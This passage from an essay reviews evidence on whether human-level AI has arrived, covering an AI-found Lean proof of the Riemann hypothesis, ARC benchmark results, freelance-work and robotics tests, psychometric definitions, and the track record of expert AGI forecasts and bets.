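The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was perhaps the most famous unproved statement in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … to complex numbers *s*. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function is zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis holds, a standard formula for that count can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,263.

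On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz had quoted earlier, said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

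The work began roughly as Dreyfus recommended, with a person in charge. He expected the person to supply the insight and the machine to do the calculation, but by Alpöge's account Claude took the lead well before the end. Skeptics also can't dismiss the result as an artifact of how a test was designed, because mathematicians had wanted the proof for its own sake for 167 years.

### Intelligence as efficiency

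Chollet thought that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. A program can become very good at a known task because programmers wrote the solution into it or because it practiced an enormous amount, and neither requires much intelligence. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Much simplified, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

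Generalization difficulty is higher the more a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs each start with 2 units of relevant knowledge and learn to play the same game equally well, one after 8 units of experience and the other after 98. The first has used 10 units in total and the second 100, so by this measure the first is ten times as intelligent.

The range of tasks matters because human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. Chollet concluded that an intelligence covering every conceivable problem is not a sensible goal, and that tests should use tasks people can learn. He called the goal "human-like" intelligence, but he meant human range and efficiency rather than human inner processes, so his goal is closer to human-level AI.

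A fair comparison also requires that people and machines start with similar knowledge. Chollet based his list of this starting knowledge on core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what infants are born knowing. The list includes the expectations about objects and goals that Lake and his colleagues described, along with the ability to compare small numbers and a basic sense of geometry, such as the difference between inside and outside. His puzzles rely on this knowledge and avoid anything people learn later, such as words or the meaning of an arrow.

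### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, contained 1,000 of these puzzles. Each shows about three examples of a grid of colored squares before and after some change. The solver has three tries to work out the change and draw the result for a new grid, with every square correct.

In one puzzle, each "before" grid contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In each "after" grid, the blue shape has not moved and the red one touches it. The red shape might drop four squares in one example and move three to the right in another, but people quickly see that in both it travels toward the blue shape until they touch. To see this, they must treat a patch of squares as a single object that keeps its shape and stops on contact.

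Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, no existing machine learning technique could approach ARC. He was right about the techniques of the time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation he later helped start, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0, and four years later, after a vast amount of additional computation, GPT-4o scored 5 percent.

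OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, changed this in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times the computation. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find easy. He expected o3 to score below 30 percent on a harder version of the test.

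ARC-AGI-2, the harder version with the same format, appeared in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds to solve each puzzle, compared with 30 on the original test. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still cited the "persistent difficulty" of ARC for large neural networks to support its theory that such networks lack systematic reasoning. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 percent on the original test. The 2026 competition winner, a program by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent without internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

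### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with simple games on a colored grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player must try things, work out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Each game starts with an easy level that teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

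ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human player needed by the number the machine needed, then squaring the result. A machine that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25 percent. ARC Prize stops a run when the machine has taken five times as many actions as the human. A machine that finished every level at that limit would score 4 percent, so the scores below 1 percent at launch mean that models left most levels unfinished.

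The human standard became somewhat easier after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, but by April it was roughly the median player among those who finished the level. That change is far too small to explain what followed.

| When in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
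| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize compares companies using its current standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI used similar settings of its own for its July result.

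Whether the adapted scores are fair depends on what the software adds. ARC Prize found that a model could score 97.1 percent on one game with a strategy that people had written with similar games in mind, and 0 on another game with the same help, so the high score measures those people's intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rejects such aids but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided it states them clearly. This seems right, because a human player remembers the reason for the last move, and a machine that can do the same has no special advantage. The adapted scores are therefore the better guide to what machines can do.

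GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. The score counts only moves in the game, not how long the machine thinks or how much it learned beforehand. The adapted run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read. Chollet's 2019 formula puts that earlier learning in the denominator, so more of it lowers the result. Astra is better than most people at learning a new game in few moves, but nobody has shown that it learns more efficiently than people when all prior experience is counted.

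Some evidence also suggests that models have practiced indirectly. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model used ARC's private code for colors, in which 3 means green, although nobody had mentioned it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a separate set of games that their designer keeps private. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Some of the rise in ARC scores therefore probably reflects familiarity with this type of puzzle.

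Chollet and his colleagues say a perfect score on their games does not prove AGI. They define AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, but the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. They are planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether machines can invent new ideas and not just apply known ones.

### Paid work and physical skill

Few jobs resemble a puzzle with one correct answer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Human judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude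 Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

That is a very large change in thirteen months, and it is harder to explain by practice on one type of problem because the projects vary so much. But a high score on puzzles does not guarantee professional-level work on these projects. Astra had nearly finished ARC-AGI-3 but fell short of the professional on about four projects in five.

Dreyfus gave a whole chapter of his 1972 book to the role of the body, and this is the area where machines have the furthest to go. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 handled car parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That is one failure in 25 attempts, which is good for a trial but poor for a factory. The automatic landing system, which Lighthill used as an example of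 ordinary engineering, had to fail less than once in ten million.

General language models can now control bodies too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis had several models attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. A model that learned largely from text can evidently use a body to some extent, which Dreyfus gave no reason to expect. But the tasks were simulated, and a person would expect to succeed at most household jobs more often than three times in five.

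### Definitions from intelligence testing

Psychologists have measured differences in human intelligence for more than a century, so some researchers have borrowed their methods to define AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. The paper scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analyzing which test results correlate. The theory places general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

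"A Definition of AGI" scores AI models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 did well in mathematics, reading and writing, but scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

A simple average can hide such a gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes averages that penalize weak spots. Suppose a machine scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 10 percent on the tenth. The ordinary average is 91. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, is 79. The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, is only 53. The stricter averages make sense if abilities depend on one another, as they often do at work, where a brilliant lawyer who forgot every client overnight could make little use of her other skills.

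Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch, smell and the control of movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their ten abilities with a list of sixteen human ones that includes all three. A machine could therefore score 100 percent on their measure without being able to tie a shoelace. That is acceptable if AGI means intellectual work, but it leaves Dreyfus's claims about physical skill untested.

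A more serious difficulty is that these tests work for people because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, and it is why a two-hour test can predict performance at school or work. Machines needn't follow this pattern. A calculator, for example, is good at arithmetic but can't read. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to psychologists' work on it. Anyone who wants to interpret a machine's score as they would a person's first needs to check that it predicts what the machine can do outside the test.

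### The claim that AGI has arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on this period as when AGI arrived, and perhaps on this model as the first AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared three days later that AGI was here. Huang had said the same months earlier, when the leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so he can't have originally based his opinion on the new results.

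Brockman and Huang quickly met resistance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's objection that its own closed puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model impressive. He also felt vindicated, because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for years and the model had recorded the rules of the games in a compact symbolic notation of its own. But he expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks, and he complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how it works.

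In 2024 Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten abilities, ranging from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making Nobel-caliber discoveries. In September Marcus estimated that Astra might have one or two of them. The Riemann proof, two months later, makes that estimate seem too low for AI as a whole. The proof would surely count as a Nobel-caliber discovery, though the list asks for little or no human involvement and Alpöge guided part of the work.

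The two sides mostly agree on what the models can do but differ on what to call it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares the definitions and finds some performance-based ones so loose that existing systems already meet them. Chollet's may be too narrow, since ARC, the test he built on it, might measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. As of November 2026, the best public model still fell short of the professional more than half the time on the Remote Labor Index, which is evidence that no public model could do the full range of people's intellectual work.

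### Moved goals or poor tests?

Optimists complain that whenever a machine performs a task, skeptics decide that the task never required intelligence. Skeptics answer that they meant the task only as a sign of intelligence, and that it turned out to be a bad one. Either side can be right. To tell which is, it helps to check what the skeptic said beforehand, and whether machines that passed the test could also do the other things it was supposed to indicate.

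Success at chess was poor evidence of human-like intelligence, since Deep Blue could do nothing else of interest. Dreyfus was still wrong, because his claim was about chess itself. He was also unusually clear in advance about what else he thought machines could not do. Paul Armer, a researcher at RAND, had asked critics to name a clearly defined task that only people could do, so that everyone would have to accept a machine's success at it as thinking. Dreyfus named the whole nonformal area, including everyday language and riddles, and said that no digital computer would manage it. He died in 2017, before language models met much of that standard, so he never had the chance to revise it.

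The optimists' complaint fits the Winograd test better. One question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." People know that "it" is the trophy, and that it would be the suitcase if the last word were "small." Levesque and his colleagues Davis and Morgenstern thought that a machine that answered many such questions correctly would very probably be thinking. By 2019 programs got more than 90 percent right. Davis and Morgenstern then helped write a review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which no longer treated success as proof of common sense. They did change their standard, but with good reason, because the programs of 2019 still failed at many other things that common sense makes easy. That reason is now much weaker, because current models answer these questions and can also discuss why the trophy won't fit, suggest a bigger suitcase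 and work out the cost of shipping.

Small specialized programs provide the best evidence that high scores on the early versions of ARC were poor signs of general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained solely on ARC data for about four hours on a single processor. The network can't write a sentence, but it solved about 76 percent of a public set of the original puzzles, roughly what o3 had scored on a private set.

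Chollet said repeatedly, before anyone came close to a perfect score, that one would not necessarily mean AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in spring 2026, when every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, he said any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. That improvement came within six months, so by his own standard it counts as real progress. In 2024, he said AGI will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI."

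The charge against Chollet is therefore mostly unfair so far, but ARC-AGI-4 could change that. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as easy for humans and hard for AI. If the new tasks call for inventions that ordinary people couldn't make either, a machine's failure at them would no longer meet his condition for saying AGI hasn't arrived.

The objection that a test was a poor sign of intelligence also gets weaker when one system passes many different tests. A chess computer and Cognizant's small network showed little about general intelligence, because each could do only one thing. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games, wrote software, and completed a fifth of the freelance projects. A skeptic can still explain away any one of these results, but would need a separate explanation for each.

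Some optimists have also changed the goal, by making it easier to reach. In 1957 Simon expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people had applied their minds to. According to Marcus, Huang's announcement lacked a definition and enough evidence.

### What machines still cannot do

The most important remaining gap is in learning on the job. A new employee gradually learns what clients want, but a language model doesn't ordinarily get better at the work by doing it. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories, the difference between standard and adapted scores on ARC-AGI-3, and Neisser's 1963 complaint all concern the ability to keep and build on experience.

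Machines also still need far more experience than people to become skilled, as they do in the game *Frostbite*. The models that learn new games quickly do so only after training on a large share of what people have written.

The quality and reliability of machines' work are uneven. Mowshowitz, who follows the newest models closely, wrote in the same newsletter that reported the Riemann proof that these models remain "remarkably bad" at writing. The best public agent still did worse than the professional on nearly 60% of freelance projects. Robots can pack car parts on a production line that engineers have prepared, but nobody has shown one that can reliably make dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

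## How well have experts judged when human-level AI would come?

Nobody knows when machines will overcome their remaining weaknesses, but experts have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the optimists' record with the skeptics'.

### Deadlines old enough to score

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
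| Simon and Newell: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | At least 29 years late |
| Simon and Newell: critics admire a computer's music | 1967 | No clear case before the 1990s |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky: the problem of creating AI is substantially solved | 1992–97 | Missed |
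| Lighthill: AI splits into separate fields | About 1997 | Partly right |
| Lighthill: still no general system that learns and handles a large body of knowledge | 2001 | Right |
| Allen and Greaves: still no singularity | 2045 | Open |

The theorem Simon predicted came late, though how late depends on what counts as discovery. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years, but people had supplied the conjecture. In music, the composer David Cope's program EMI wrote pieces in the 1990s that some trained listeners took for Chopin. Simon was therefore much better at predicting what machines would do than when they would do it.

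The skeptics were more accurate about timing, but their predictions were easier to make. Anyone who predicted every year from 1957 to 2006 that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years was right all fifty times, even if they knew nothing about computers. But the same rule would give no warning when human-level AI was less than ten years away. Lighthill deserves more credit because his argument about the combinatorial explosion explained the failures of his time.

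The date Allen and Greaves forecast is still 19 years away and could turn out to be right. But their main reason for expecting a long wait, that the software would require a deep science of cognition, already looks weak.

### What the surveys found

Confident people are more likely to make public predictions, so surveys are a better guide to what most experts thought. In 1972 Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at the adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the answers as 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Either way, the middle answer was fifty years, or 2022. Only about three in ten expected human-level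 AI within twenty years, so most of Michie's colleagues were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky.

In 2006, researchers at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence." Of the 123 people who voted, 41 percent said more than fifty years and another 41 percent said never. The organizers also asked a question about psychology, which was when people would understand the mental steps of human thought well enough to simulate them. Half of the 89 who answered chose either a hundred years or more, or never.

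In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey, and 170 replied. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2022, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Of the 170 respondents, 115 came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped organize, and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. Those 29 gave a median date of 2050 for a 50 percent chance.

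They also asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, with 48 percent, ahead of neural networks with 40 percent and large datasets with 36 percent. Training neural networks on very large datasets later made the most progress, with little help from cognitive science, so the respondents misjudged which research would matter most, and perhaps also when human-level AI would come.

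The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace that contacts people who have published at leading AI conferences. The group uses a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question is about what is feasible, and in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* the group told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

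Experts surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved only to 2059 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest date as 2042. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and analyzed 1,580 replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

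The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more recent panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at AI companies. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's median forecast for AGI in spring 2026 was 2050.

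| Survey | Respondents | What they had to date | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
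| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | 90 percent of non-physical tasks, better than top experts | 2050 |

Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* describes a 2023 poll of 231 experts on whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of those experts, 45 percent called it likely and 49 percent called it unlikely.

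### Two inquiries by the AAAI

AAAI, the field's main scientific society, has looked at the future of AI twice. In 2008 it asked a panel of leading researchers, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden, to consider the "nature and timing" of potential successes, including human-level abilities. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), give no date in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They report general skepticism about an "intelligence explosion," in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and add that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

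In the second inquiry, in 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up existing AI systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Skeptics often cite this figure. AAAI reports that of the 475 people who took part in the survey, 67 percent were mainly in academia, 19 percent were mainly in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Every topic was optional. Only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other embodied systems, and only 36 percent answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76 percent is therefore probably a share of a group much smaller than 475.

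The question was about "scaling up current AI approaches." Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a question about large language models, which are only one current approach. The question also had no deadline and did not cover other methods, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2035. In the terms used earlier, that answer is a method claim. It is hard to test now because companies have since added much more reinforcement learning to their models, and someone would have to decide whether this is a new approach or the approach of early 2025 on a larger scale.

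### Why the dates deserve little trust

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI) and others when they would be able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of occupations should be feasible no later than HLMI. But in the 2024 survey, the respondents' dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the gap. Thinking of occupations may remind people of particular jobs that seem hard to automate, but whatever the cause, the gap is strong evidence that the respondents had no settled date in mind.

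Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks some people for the year when the chance of human-level AI reaches 50 percent, and others for the chance by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, finds that such differences can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction.

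Analysts must also choose how to combine the experts' answers. If three experts put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5, 20 and 95 percent, the mean is 40 percent and the median is 20. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that this choice has a large effect on the results, and expresses very low confidence that the median is the better method. In its combined analysis of the 2023 survey's questions about tasks and occupations, the median expert put the chance of full automation at 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103, a wide range that a headline giving only "2047" leaves out.

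Forecasters usually measure their skill by checking many forecasts. When a good weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so nobody has a record of correct forecasts of it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for other signs of skill in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), a study of 95 dated predictions. Over a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. AI Impacts later reported an error in their analysis, so the study is weak evidence that experts know no more than amateurs. Experts still have to show that they know more, and none has yet done so for this question.

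Past failures are a poor guide too, partly because people exaggerate them. Muehlhauser found real hype between 1956 and 1973, but he also found that later writers overstated it by repeating a few famous predictions. A reader who thinks the whole field promised human-level AI by 1980 will give too little weight to what researchers say now.

Historical patterns are also an unreliable guide. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, noted that early successes in AI had been followed by philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties around 1958 and again around 1988, and saw a third round starting in 2018. The criticism came as predicted, but the next eight years also brought language models and the fastest progress in the field's history. Optimists can misuse patterns too. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams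 extrapolated from the growth of coal production to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They argue that disputes over AI's future depend more on people's beliefs about history than on technical facts. This would help explain why, as Sarma and colleagues observe, people with similar training in the same organization can reach very different conclusions from the same data.

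### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

Forecasts of particular abilities can be checked much sooner. In AI Impacts' first survey, researchers expected machines to match people at translation by 2024, at high-school essays by 2026 and at writing a bestseller by 2049. Their forecast was about right for translation and a few years too late for essays. In 2009 a group led by Seth Baum asked 21 people at a conference on AGI when machines would be able to pass a third-grade exam and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and the median answers were 2030 and 2045. Language models could pass third-grade exams by the early 2020s. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct in November 2026, was research of Nobel caliber, though Claude had some human guidance.

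Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Those who overestimated progress were mostly company leaders, and they did so only slightly. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

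Optimists fare worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Geoffrey Hinton was wrong that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk was wrong that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site also marks Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrong for predicting that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrong for predicting that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

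The two scorecards conflict less than they seem to. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was wrong about the year but right about the direction, much as Todd's rule suggests. Hinton made a different kind of mistake. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so a program that does it well does not replace the radiologist. Eighteen months is also a short period, and people who underestimated progress on tests might still be right about AGI.

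Some forecasts can hardly be scored. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026," which remains true even if AGI doesn't arrive that year. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027, but Lee points out that it doesn't define the term. The report grades its own predictions each year, and without a definition, next year's grade for AGI will depend mainly on the grader's judgment. Of the previous ten predictions, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

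### Hofstadter, Patel and others who changed their minds

Bart Selman co-chaired the skeptical panel of 2008–2009. In the slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, he reported that many AI researchers had changed their views within five years, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and Mitchell's former teacher, changed his mind much more painfully. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes be bored with chess. Deep Blue's 1997 victory refuted this. In 2022 he was still unimpressed by language models. When he and a colleague asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time of just over 18 hours, which he took as a sign of how hollow it was.

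A year later, Hofstadter said in an interview that it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing." He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and now thought they might soon leave it far behind. He had long believed that thought depends on loops, in which a mind's activity feeds back on itself. He was shocked that a network could do so much when its signals travel in only one direction for each word it produces. His change of mind is good evidence that language models did something his theory had ruled out, but when he said machines might soon surpass us, he was expressing a fear more than making a forecast.

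Dwarkesh Patel had been a moderate skeptic. In 2025 he argued that AGI was not close because language models couldn't learn on the job, and guessed that AI wouldn't learn white-collar work as easily as people do until 2032. As late as 2026, he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics.

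Patel's inference from mathematics to every field is the weakest part of this argument. A computer can check a proof, but not a legal strategy or a biography. AI research is in between, since an experiment may give a clear result but somebody has to choose which experiment is worth running. The case for fast progress is therefore stronger for AI research than for every field, unless automated researchers find a way to train on open-ended work.

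### Those who expect a longer wait or slower effects

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will determine how soon it affects society. For example, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to retrain its staff and decide who is liable for the program's mistakes. Their claim is mainly about effects, so even the arrival of human-level AI would not refute it.

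Many economists also expect modest effects. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. If AI progress was moderate, respondents expected it to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth. Even if progress was rapid, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4 percent a year.

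Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, disagrees with Patel about dates. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, which was late by the standards of 2026 but slightly earlier than the median in any of AI Impacts' surveys.

LeCun disagrees about how to reach human-level AI. In 2025, according to Fortune, he said that making language models larger would not be enough. He expects machines to get there through models of the physical world instead.

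The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who sat on AAAI's 2025 panel, made his skepticism unusually easy to check by publishing a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promising to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than." He expected no machine with the continuing existence of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He did not expect to live to see a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does. Language models can already explain what a six-year-old would think in many situations, but they do little that resembles a dog's life. Brooks's scorecards are a good model for other skeptics, although "no earlier than" predictions, like Lighthill's, count as right until someone builds what they rule out.

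### Two bets

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Judges in a Turing test hold written conversations with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who talked to a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. The bet's rules are much stricter, since three judges must each spend two hours with every candidate. The bet is still unsettled, but Kurzweil looks much more likely to win than he did in 2002.

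Marcus and Brundage made their bet at the end of 2024. If AI can do at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent.

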